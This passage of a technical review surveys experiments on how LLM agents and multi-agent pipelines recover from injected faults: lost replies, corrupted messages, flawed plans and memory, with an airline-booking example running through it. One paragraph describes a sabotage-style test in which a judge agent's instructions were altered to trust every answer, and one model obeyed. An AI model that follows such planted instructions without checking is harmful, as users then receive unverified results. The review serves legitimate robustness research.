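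The tasks also gave the larger model little opportunity to outperform the smaller one. On completed runs without faults, the larger model scored 8.37 and the smaller one 8.13. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one, but about half of that gap existed without faults. Of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs, 18 hit the time limit. Both models ran on a single desktop computer, where a larger model would normally be slower, so some of these failures may be due more to the hardware than to how the model handled faults.

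Zhu and colleagues report a related pattern across six open models. For each tenfold increase in size, success on clean tasks rose by about 17.9 points, but the recovery rate rose by only 4.9. They conclude that ordinary improvements in capability don't improve recovery at the same pace.

Comparing six models from several developers can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Two of the six are Qwen3.5 models, one with about 11 times as many parameters as the other, and their clean success rates were 41.5% and 42.0%. The fitted line predicts a gain of over 18 points for that difference in size, so most of its slope probably reflects differences between developers. Both studies leave open whether a larger model of the same kind would recover better.

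### Good plans and bad plans

A planner helps only if its plans are good enough. In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues (2026) measured what a plan contributes by writing the plans themselves. Their benchmark has 5,040 tasks with 30 simulated software tools, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. They tested seven models, all from 2024 or 2025.

Ao and colleagues wrote four prompts for every task. The first contained only the essential information, and the second also asked the model to reason step by step. The third contained a detailed plan calculated with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of the possible states, actions and chances of each outcome. The calculation looks for the sequence of tool calls with the highest expected success when tools can fail. The fourth contained a plan with deliberate flaws, such as missing steps, wrong parameters or tools in the wrong order.

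| Model | No plan | Reason step by step | Sound plan | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 51.4% | 50.8% | 62.1% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3% | 51.1% | 60.1% | 20.0% |

All seven models scored 6 to 18 points higher with a sound plan than without one. Step-by-step reasoning made no difference on average, so the improvement came from the plan's content and not from extra reasoning.

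A flawed plan had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o-mini still did almost 12 points better than it had with no plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash did 34 points worse. If a planner wrote sound plans a fraction $x$ of the time and flawed ones otherwise, Gemini would break even when

$$60.1x + 20.0(1-x) = 54.3,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.86$. More than one flawed plan in seven would make the planner harmful for this model, while GPT-4o-mini would benefit from any mixture. The flaws were artificial, and a real planner's mistakes could be milder or worse. Still, the same planner could help one model and badly hurt another.

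Each task is limited to ten conversational turns, so a wasted call can keep an agent from finishing. Suppose each turn allows one tool call and a task needs eight successful calls. An agent that simply repeats every failed call would finish in time in about 68% of runs, but in only about 44% if it wasted one turn on an unnecessary call. A plan that prevents one wasted call would therefore make the agent much more likely to finish, and an architecture that adds a redundant call would make it much less likely to.

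*ResiliBench* probably overstates what an agent's own planner would achieve. The algorithm that wrote the sound plans had a model of the tools and their failures, and the agent received the plan without using a call to produce it. Full success also requires running the tools in the proper sequence, so a sound plan contains part of the answer. The tools fail 20% of the time under every prompt, and without a failure-free condition for comparison, it is unclear whether the plans helped agents deal with failures or just helped them understand the task.

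### Remembering earlier failures

The benefit of a memory likewise depends on its content. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without a "Bayesian Tool Memory" on customer-service tasks with injected faults. The memory is a block of text in the model's context that contains statistics on how often runs succeeded after a given error from a given tool, a map of tools that can replace one another, and rules for when to retry, verify a result or hand the problem to a person.

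Only the statistics are memory in the usual sense, while the map and the rules are more like a manual. Chen and colleagues tested the whole package on 402 retail tasks that they had not used to calculate the statistics. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the loss of reliability in points in the last column.

| Model | Memory | Clean | With faults | Reliability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
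| Qwen3-4B | no | 64.3 | 20.1 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 65.3 | 36.9 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 58.3 | 33.3 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 57.2 | 39.3 | −7.1 |

The package barely changed clean performance and made both models more resilient. The gain for Qwen3-4B is more than three times its standard error of about 4.6 points, but the gain for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. Both models are small, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the memory with any of the larger models in their study.

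They then took the package apart with Qwen3-4B on all 1,339 retail tasks. The table shows success rates with faults, in per cent.

| Content in the context | Fixed during the test | Updated after every run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.2 | – |
| Statistics only | 24.9 | – |
| Map and rules, statistics starting blank | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| Everything | 37.8 | 41.6 |

With fixed content, the map of substitutes and the rules for retrying supplied 10.5 of the 14.6 points gained. On their own, statistics on past failures added just 1.7 points, which could be chance. The agent doesn't need memory to use the map or the rules.

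Updating the statistics after each run was more useful. An agent that started with the map, the rules and blank statistics gained about 7 points by learning during the test. However, the updates used the benchmark's pass/fail result for each run. Bob's agent would have no such result, so it would have to judge for itself whether the booking was right, and a wrong judgment would go into the memory. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much these figures varied between repeated tests.

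The benchmark limits faults in ways that a real service can't guarantee, which favours advice to persist. About 40% of ordinary calls fail or return bad data, but a run can have at most five such faults, and the same tool can't have more than two in a row. A third attempt therefore always works unless the tool is blocked for the whole run. After the fifth random fault, further calls to unblocked tools carry no risk of another.

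The benefit depended heavily on the type of fault. With the memory, success rose from 12.4% to 32.5% with timeouts and from 6.2% to 31.2% with server errors. It rose by less than 3 points with stale data and fell from 33.8% to 29.2% with factually wrong data. Chen and colleagues don't explain the fall, and chance is hard to rule out without the number of runs for each type. The overall pattern matches the results for reflection and the warning prompt, which also depend on a sign that something is wrong.

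### When the memory goes out of date

Chen and colleagues kept the fault rates constant, so a record from an early run was still a good guide to a later one. Real services have outages and then recover. Their memory estimates the chance of recovery from counts, as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\text{recoveries}}{\text{recoveries} + \text{failures}},$$

where both counts include some starting values. (This is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate.)

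Suppose Bob's agent has recorded eight recoveries and two failures after errors from the hold tool, so its estimate is 0.8. Then the airline's service has problems one morning and ten runs fail, which lowers the estimate to 8/20, or 0.4. Once the service is working again, the agent needs 40 recoveries in a row to get back to 0.8. If the low estimate makes the agent retry less often, this may take even longer, because it will have fewer chances to record a recovery. Giving old records less weight would help, but useful old records would also count for less.

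*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* describes this kind of persistence for wrong records in general. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not measure how much it matters under faults, because no true record became false during the experiment. A test that could measure this would break a tool for a set period, repair it, and then compare the agent with a copy that had no memory of the outage.

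### A lost reply and a second seat

Planning, memory and retrying all rely on the agent being able to tell whether its last action worked. It can't tell after a timeout, because the action may have succeeded and only the reply was lost, as when an airline books a seat but its confirmation never arrives. Most fault injectors leave out this case.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied lost replies directly. An operation is idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a charge to an account isn't. A request key makes a non-idempotent operation behave like an idempotent one by letting the service discard repeated requests.

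In the full version of Xu's system, the harness combines such keys with saved state and a way to look up what happened. Suppose the airline's tool creates a new booking each time it runs. Bob's request would then go like this:

1. Before calling the airline, the harness gives the booking an identifier and derives a key from it. It writes to disk that the booking is in progress.
2. The airline receives the request, books AA-500 for Bob and stores the key with the booking. The reply gets lost.
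3. The harness times out. Its saved record still lists the booking as in progress, so it knows that the outcome is uncertain.
4. The harness asks the airline whether a booking with that key exists. If so, it marks the booking as complete and gives the model the result. If the airline is sure that no booking exists, the harness can safely send the request. If the airline can't tell, the booking stays unresolved and a person has to check.

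Each of these parts prevents a different problem. Without a key that the airline checks, an agent that retries after step 3 buys a second seat. Without the saved record, a harness that crashes after step 2 may restart with no trace of the booking, even though Bob has a seat. With the key and the record but no lookup, Bob won't get a second seat, but his agent can't tell him whether the booking went through.

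### Xu's experiment

Xu built 24 test cases and collected 96 responses to them from two language models. Xu then replayed those responses through different versions of the harness, injected ten kinds of fault, and ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. No model ran during the trials. The actions in the trials were adding an alert, writing to a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. A separate database recorded every action that took effect, so Xu could compare it with the harness's own record of what had happened.

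In one set of trials, the action took effect but the reply was lost or late. The Linux results were:

| Version of the harness | Repeated actions | Outcome left unclear | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Keys and saved record, no lookup | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

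Keys prevented every repeated action, but without the lookup the agent never learned what had happened. Windows showed the same pattern, with one trial missing. In a separate set of crashes and repeated requests, each simpler version repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did.

Xu also removed the saved record and the functions that depend on it. The service still rejected repeats, so there were no duplicates in 300 trials. But in all 170 relevant trials, an action took effect and the harness had no finished record of it. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. Because Xu removed several functions at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

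Whether an action was duplicated depended on its type. The simpler versions repeated all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket updates, but none of the 34 case transitions. A transition requires the case to be in a particular earlier state, so the service rejected the second request. An airline gets the same protection if confirming a booking uses up a held seat. The ticket figures may exaggerate the harm, since writing the same value twice counts as a repeat even though the ticket ends up correct.

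The finding that keys don't enable recovery depends partly on how Xu's harness treats unfinished actions. If an action is still in progress, the harness reports it as unclear instead of sending it again. Many commercial services return the original result when they receive a key they have seen before. With such a service, resending the request would reveal the outcome without repeating the action, as long as the harness still had the key. After a crash, the harness would still need the saved record, but it might not need a separate lookup.

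The counts of 100 out of 100 are less decisive than they look, because the trials with lost replies used only 12 distinct cases and ordinary code usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. The simpler versions also have no recovery procedure, so their design ruled out eventual success. Xu, the sole author, built the harness, the service and the tests and has not released the data, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that the parts do different jobs, and it can't be used to estimate how often lost replies cause duplicates in practice.

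### What recovery code costs

The full version handled between one seventh and one eighth as many operations per second as the simplest one. This slows the whole agent less, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The median delay on Windows grew by about 91 milliseconds, while a model call in the experiments by Iannillo and colleagues typically took between 2 and 15 seconds. The 95th percentile delay grew more, by 1.3 seconds. In 1,000 clean trials, every version completed every permitted action, so the recovery code didn't lower clean success on these tasks.

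The full version did introduce a new way to fail, because it also writes a tamper-evident record of each action and doesn't mark the action complete until that record is written. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In 25 trials with faults, the simplest version finished correctly and the full version didn't, even though the action had taken effect exactly once. A checker that aborts the run when its own call fails has a similar effect. Stopping may be right for a payment, but a developer might prefer to continue without the record when sending an alert that someone needs to see.

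Xu replayed fixed requests, so the experiment also leaves out the model, the least predictable part of an agent. The key depends partly on the action's exact content, so a model that rewords its retry gets a new key, as Wang and colleagues warn. The service in the experiment checks for conflicting content under the same action, but this helps only if the harness recognises the new request as the same booking. When the harness reports an unclear outcome, the model still has to tell Bob that the outcome is unclear instead of starting another booking with a new identifier and key.

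## Experiments that break messages between agents

Splitting Bob's booking between two agents adds a message that can get lost. The harm from a lost message depends on how the developer has connected the agents.

### Three workflows and three places to break them

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026). They chose 100 tasks from five domains: shopping, shop administration and forum tasks on simulated websites, repairs to real software, and office work in a simulated company. They ran each task three times with each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) in each of three workflows:

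- *Sequential*: a Planner sends a request to a Worker, which uses the tools. The Worker sends its findings to a Verifier. The Verifier checks them and passes them to a Decision agent, which gives the answer.
- *Flat*: the same chain, plus a direct line from the Worker to the Decision agent that carries a second copy of the findings.
- *Hierarchical*: a Supervisor sends the request to the Worker, gets the findings back, checks them and decides.

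The injector can break the request sent to the Worker (for Bob, the instruction to search), the observation a tool returns (the list of flights), or the finished evidence passed to the agent that checks it (the message "AA-500, 300").

The main experiment has six fault conditions. One deletes the request, and the other five affect the evidence handover: the message never arrives, misses its deadline, arrives with parts missing, arrives with wrong content, or is replaced by an old message. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with a fault, and 15,882 of them got far enough for the fault to occur.

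Flat succeeded in 53.0% of these runs, Sequential in 3.3% and Hierarchical in 3.2%. Flat kept 38% to 63% of its successes from matching runs without a fault, depending on the model, while the other two kept about 3%. In a matched comparison, switching to another model made at most 4.5% of failed runs succeed, while switching to Flat made 19% to 27% succeed.

### How much the second path explains

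Flat is Sequential with one more connection, so in this case an added component made the system far more tolerant of faults. But much of this advantage comes from the design of the experiment.

The Worker sends its second copy before the injector acts, so a fault in the handover can damage only one of the two copies. Five of the six fault conditions occur in the handover. Flat's success rate was 66.5 points higher than Sequential's when the evidence message never arrived, and 42.3 points higher when it arrived with wrong content. When the injector broke the request or the observation, the two differed by less than 0.7 points because both of Flat's paths depended on the same missing information.

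The size of the difference depends on which faults are tested. Zhou and colleagues also compared the workflows under five conditions, only two of which affect the handover. The difference averaged about 22 points across those five conditions, compared with 50 points in the main experiment.

Sequential's near-total failure is almost inevitable when the message disappears. The handover carries its only copy of the evidence, and the basic workflow doesn't resend it, so the Decision agent is left without evidence.

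Every faulted run also contains a fault by design, so the results show how much harm a fault does when it happens. A real system's losses also depend on how often faults happen. If one handover in a hundred went wrong, Sequential would lose about one in a hundred of its clean successes. Networks also repair many problems before any agent could notice them. When Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself in 3,600 runs, for example by dropping packets, 36.0% of the runs showed no symptom in the messages that agents received.

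All three workflows use several agents, so the experiment compares ways of connecting agents. Without a single-agent workflow for comparison, it can't show whether splitting the work made the tasks less reliable.

### A second chance to look

Agents can also recover from a lost message without a second path. In the administration tasks, the Worker loops through the pages of an online shop's back office, reading a table and then calling the next tool. The results table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded after a message disappeared, as a range across the three models. It covers only runs whose clean counterpart succeeded.

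| Workflow | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 56–91 | 35–76 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | 55–95 | 35–75 | 0 |
| Flat | 55–87 | 35–79 | 94–100 |

Many Sequential and Hierarchical runs succeeded after losing an observation, even without a second path. To find out how, Zhou and colleagues examined the traces of 110 runs of these two types that had lost an observation, all with the DeepSeek model. In 82 of them, the Worker later received another table from the tool, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When an evidence handover was lost instead, no run included another tool call afterward, because the browsing had already finished.

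Here a later tool call allowed recovery, although extra calls usually mean more exposure to faults. In the forum, software and office tasks, the Worker never looked again after a lost request or observation, and no run succeeded. For Bob, a lost flight list would do little harm if the Worker searched again before reporting. A lost fare message would be worse, since the Worker would have finished by then, with no indication that anyone still needed the fare.

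### Messages that arrive incomplete

A missing message at least gives the system something to notice. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the agents carry on after the fault without rejecting the message or stopping, and the run later fails. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share varied greatly with the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
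|---|---|
| Evidence with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with wrong content | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

The overall figure would rise or fall with the mix of faults, and only about two-thirds of the failures have complete records.

Flat's second path hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs in a matched comparison. Because Flat had so few failures of other kinds, silent ones made up about half of its remaining failures. On the software tasks, every Flat run failed when the evidence arrived with parts missing, even though the direct line carried an intact copy. One likely explanation is that the Decision agent still receives the damaged message and needs some reason to prefer the intact copy. If the damaged message had disappeared, the agent would have had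 only the intact copy to use.

Some silent failures are less serious than they sound, because a run can fail for incomplete evidence even when its answer is correct. The 76.2% is therefore not a rate of wrong answers. In one forum run, the Verifier accepted evidence that lacked three required fields, and the run counted as a failure although the final answer was correct. That may be the right verdict for an audit, but the missing fields wouldn't matter to a user who only wanted the answer.

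Tan, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with AgentChaos (2026), a tool that alters a model's replies on their way back to the agent program. In a multi-agent system, a shortened reply can become a shortened message to the next agent. The tool has 65 fault settings, and its developers tried it on five agent systems with four models. Faults lowered pass@1 by up to 50 points, though the typical drop may be far smaller. Truncated and empty replies did more harm than faults that looked more severe, because they spread without an error message. Truncation was also hard to trace, with a diagnostic accuracy of only 4.3%.

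### Sending again and looking again

In another 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues added two kinds of protection. One resends messages that don't arrive and discards duplicates. The other checks that the evidence contains what the task requires and, if it doesn't, fetches the information again without repeating the action that produced it.

Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending messages and removing duplicates rescued 72, and checking the evidence rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Resending raised success after a lost message from 0% to 100%. Checking the evidence raised success from 55.6% to 100% when parts were missing and from 50.0% to 100% when the message referred to the wrong item. A developer worried about lost messages could therefore add ordinary resending code to Sequential before adding another path.

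Protection works only as long as the fault leaves some route open. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting more and more of the routes, with 18 runs for each entry. The table shows how many succeeded without and with both protections:

| What the fault corrupts | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handover | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| Handover and every recovery message | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
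| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the last row, Flat no longer has the advantage it had in the main experiment. AgentChaos likewise reports that persistent faults override the advantages of better architectures.

The check added no model calls and never caused an unnecessary second look in the clean runs. Compared with looking twice every time, it saved two web requests per run, making 11 instead of 13 in Sequential and 13 instead of 15 in Flat. But a developer has to specify in advance what complete evidence looks like. A list of required fields would catch a message without a fare, but not a flight list with AA-500 missing.

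### Giving later agents the original problem

Sometimes a later agent can work out missing information without another message or tool call. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, using 120 math word problems and four open models. In a chain of four agents, the first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the result and the fourth formatted the answer. Each agent after the first normally saw only the previous agent's message.

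In every faulted run, the researchers inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output. They showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when none of the later agents saw the original problem and when all three did. Accuracy under fault was calculated from the reported ratios.

| Model | Clean, problem hidden | Clean, problem shown | Fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem shown | Reliability cost |
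|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 86.7 | 20.8 | 60.0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 57.5 | −25.8 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 19.2 | 58.3 | −40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 38.3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | −5.0 |

Showing the problem again nearly tripled success under the fault for every model. The reliability cost is negative for all four models, but the 95% interval excludes zero only for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Llama did so badly without the fault that adding it had no measurable effect.

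The extra text made the prompts longer, so Bu and colleagues also ran the pipeline with some or all of the problem's words replaced by blanks. Under the fault, Qwen3-14B's pipeline kept 22% of its clean accuracy with every word blanked and 69% with every word visible. The improvement therefore came from the problem's content, not the prompt's length.

Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the agent that directly received the faulty message. This alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the fault from 20.8% to 53.3% and used about 60 extra tokens per problem. Giving the problem to a second agent as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and giving it to a third made no difference.

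Passing on the full history of messages was a poor substitute for passing on the problem itself, because the history includes the false step. An added inspector also depended on seeing the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could see it than with one that couldn't. With both Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers. Bu and colleagues describe the inspector test as exploratory, and they fixed their statistical plan only after seeing the main accuracy figures. Effects this large would probably still appear under a stricter plan, but they come from one small set of problems and one artificial fault.

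Showing every agent the original problem also works unusually well for word problems, because the text contains everything an agent needs. Bob's request gives the cities and the date but no fares. Showing it to the booking agent might help the agent notice a wrong date in a message, but it couldn't restore a lost fare. Even with the problem shown to every agent, the faulted pipelines solved fewer problems than one direct call to the same model, which doesn't depend on messages from earlier agents.

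### When an agent is wrong

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024; not the *BenchTrace* team), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found hierarchical systems the most resilient, which seems to contradict the 3.2% for Hierarchical in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones. They tested the systems on coding, maths, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones.

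The results conflict partly because the two experiments use "hierarchical" for different structures. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical system has a single Worker, so the Supervisor has only one source of evidence. In one of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, a judge hears two debaters, and in the other, several agents work on the problem over several rounds. They attribute the resilience to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same subtask. In both experiments, the final agent in the best systems had more than one source of evidence.

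The kind of fault explains the rest. When an agent makes a mistake, its message still arrives, and another agent can compare it with a different answer or send it back. When a message never arrives, the recipient has nothing to check, so only another copy or a new request can help. But a copy doesn't help when the agent is mistaken. If Bob's Worker chose BA-200 in error, both of Flat's paths would carry BA-200 to the Decision agent. A second Worker that ran its own search could help with either fault, though it would need more calls. Neither team tried the other's fault on its own systems, so this explanation is inferred from how the systems work and has not been tested directly.

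In all three experiments, recovery depended on whether the system could still get the information it needed from a source the fault had not affected. That source was a spare copy or a later tool call in one experiment, the original problem in another, and a second agent's answer in the third. An added component can reduce the loss of reliability if it provides such a source, but one that only passes along what it received adds another handover without giving the system a new way to recover.

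Huang and colleagues also introduced faults into an agent working alone, which allows a rare comparison between one agent and several. The table shows average scores out of 100 with GPT-3.5. The last two columns show the loss in reliability relative to the single agent, in points, for each kind of fault.

| System | Clean | Faulty instructions | Errors in messages | Cost, instructions | Cost, messages |
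|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.0 | 21.7 | 31.7 | – | – |
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | −9.0 | +1.0 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | −15.9 | −2.2 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | −19.9 | −11.4 |

All the teams scored higher than the single agent under both faults, but the comparison favours them because a fault in the single agent affects the whole system, while a team with one faulty agent still has healthy members. A team also has more members that can go wrong. If each agent had a 5% chance of putting errors in its messages, a team of four would have at least one such agent in about 18.5% of runs. If every member's errors do the same harm, the expected loss would be about the same for a single agent (0.8 points) and a hierarchical team of four (0.9 points), because the team would lose less from each fault but have faults more often.

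Errors do more harm in some roles than in others. In one hierarchical system, accuracy on 50 maths questions fell from 28% to 20% when the problem-solving agent was faulty. It fell to 14% when a critic was also faulty, and to 12% when the planner was faulty instead of the critic. Each question is worth two percentage points, so the last two results differ by only one question.

Adding checkers helped far more than choosing between similar roles. In a linear coding system called Self-collaboration, errors in the programmer's messages lowered the success rate from 76.2% to 40.9%. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge doubtful messages and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected them. With both changes, the system solved 76.8% of tasks when the messages had no added errors and 73.8% when they did, so the drop caused by errors shrank by 32.3 points. The test did not include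 failures of the inspector itself.

Even without those changes, the system solved 75.6% of tasks when the injected mistakes broke the rules of the programming language, because it runs the code, which exposes such errors. Code that ran but did the wrong thing went undetected far more often. As with incomplete messages, the harmful errors were those that looked normal to the recipient.

### Shared messages and misplaced trust

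*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles that share one pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its judge can send an answer back for correction. In Camel, two agents converse while they shop on a simulated website. The researchers took the tasks each system had completed without a fault and scored the system by the share it still completed with one.

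When key details went missing, MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes because later roles could find the details in the shared pool. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. When the injector made the plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT kept only 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, because its fixed sequence had no step for repairing a plan. Table-Critic, which has a correction loop, kept more than 89%.

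These differences are consistent with some systems having another route to the information, but each system worked on a different type of task, which may explain part of them. The scoring also exaggerates the harm to unreliable systems. Camel completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks without faults, and Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition. Camel would probably have failed some of the tasks it had completed if it had run them again without faults, but the scoring counts all such losses as effects of the fault.

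MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes when message delivery was faulty. The faults were duplicate messages, messages sent back to their sender and messages sent to the wrong agents, all of which MetaGPT filters out with ordinary code. None of the faults deleted a message, so the result doesn't conflict with the heavy losses in *When Messages Go Wrong*.

Having the right information doesn't help a checker whose instructions prevent it from using that information. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust every answer unconditionally, then planted errors in the answers. The system kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. This test resembles sabotage more than an unreliable network, though a developer could write a similar instruction by accident.

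The researchers also made requests vague, for example by changing "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes when requests were vague or contradictory. Unlike Gupta's rewordings, which preserve the correct outcome, vague requests omit information that only the user has. However the agents are arranged, they cannot recover it unless one of them can ask the user, and some of the systems didn't allow that.

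### A late message

Delays can also spread from one agent to the next. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of delaying a single message by one second on 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each. In a two-agent demonstration, runs took 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software, they took 59.2 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was 6.6 seconds.

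A delay that grew this much could push a long workflow past its time limit. But the one-second wait doesn't change the message, so it seems unlikely to create a minute of extra work. The run time of a system like ChatDev may vary by that much anyway, because its agents don't always take the same number of turns. The large gap between the mean and the median also suggests that a few very long runs account for most of the average. Comparing two sets of runs without the delay would show how much of the 59 seconds is ordinary variation.

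## Comparisons of one agent with several on equal budgets

Most experiments that disrupt messages between agents compare one team with another, so they can't show whether Bob's booking should involve a team at all. Answering that requires comparing a team with a single agent on the same budget. Three agents together do more reasoning and make more tool calls than one, and a single agent might do just as well if it were allowed the same amount of both.

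Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to hold the allowance constant. (This is a different Kim from the one behind *ReflAct*.) They injected no faults, gave every system the same tools and task prompts, and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five designs:

- *Single*: one agent in a loop.
- *Independent*: three agents work without contact, and an aggregator joins their outputs together.
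- *Centralized*: an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and checks what they return.
- *Decentralized*: three agents debate with one another.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, design and benchmark. The table shows average success rates in per cent, some calculated from the relative changes or the rates for each model. It omits Hybrid, which usually did about as well as Centralized.

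| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

Kim and colleagues report changes relative to the single agent ranging from +80.8% (Centralized on financial analysis) to −70.0% (Independent on crafting), equal to a gain of 28 percentage points and a loss of 40. Both are far too large to be due to chance. The last two rows are much less certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks, so the 95% interval for each model's rate extends roughly 20 points either way.

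The crafting tasks show how a team can waste effort. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In the centralized team, one agent researches the recipe, a second checks an inventory that everyone can already see, and a third does the crafting, though only the third was needed. On financial questions, the single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and often didn't search widely enough, while a team could divide the sources among its agents.

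The 17% for Independent is partly due to a weak design. Its aggregator doesn't compare the three outputs or take a vote, so the system makes three attempts but can't choose the best one.

### What a fixed budget does to a team

Suppose the budget is 12 turns and a task takes eight turns in sequence. One agent finishes with four turns to spare. If three agents get four turns each, none can finish alone, and passing the work along uses up turns too. If the task is instead three separate searches of four turns each, both the team and the single agent complete them all. By this count, a team on a fixed budget can't get more done than a single agent, though it can finish sooner. It would succeed more often only if its agents worked better with shorter contexts, brought different ideas or caught one another's mistakes.

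A developer who adds agents would normally give each one its own budget and pay more in total. An equal-budget comparison may therefore understate how well the team would do in practice. It tests only whether one agent would do better with the same money.

The budgets in this study don't look equal, though. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems on total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, and gave the single agent more rounds to compensate for working alone. But according to their appendix, the single agent gets at most 10 iterations, while the decentralized team gets up to 27 and the centralized team up to 45 (five rounds in which three agents take up to three iterations each).

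The turns that the agents took fit the appendix better:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Coordination overhead | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Successes per 1,000 tokens, as published | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The overhead is the percentage of extra turns compared with the single agent. Kim and colleagues also describe it as a count of messages between agents, but that can't be right, since Independent agents exchange no messages and still have an overhead of 58%.

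The last row is also hard to reconcile with equal budgets. Hybrid's average success rate was 45.2%, almost the same as the single agent's 46.6%, so if both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would be almost the same too. The fivefold gap in successes per token implies that Hybrid used nearly five times as many tokens. Perhaps the matching covered reasoning but not the messages and repeated context.

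Extra turns should help a team, so its losses on crafting are more convincing and its gain on financial analysis is less convincing. A single agent with 27 turns might have closed some of the 28-point gap on financial analysis.

### Two measures called error amplification

Kim and colleagues define two measures of how teams amplify errors, and the difference between them is huge. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

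$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - \text{team's success rate}}{1 - \text{single agent's success rate}}.$$

A value above 1 means that the team fails more often. Three cases from the study show the range:

| Case | Calculation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, Independent | 0.830 ÷ 0.432 | 1.92 |
| Crafting, Centralized | 0.718 ÷ 0.432 | 1.66 |
| Financial analysis, Centralized | 0.369 ÷ 0.651 | 0.57 |

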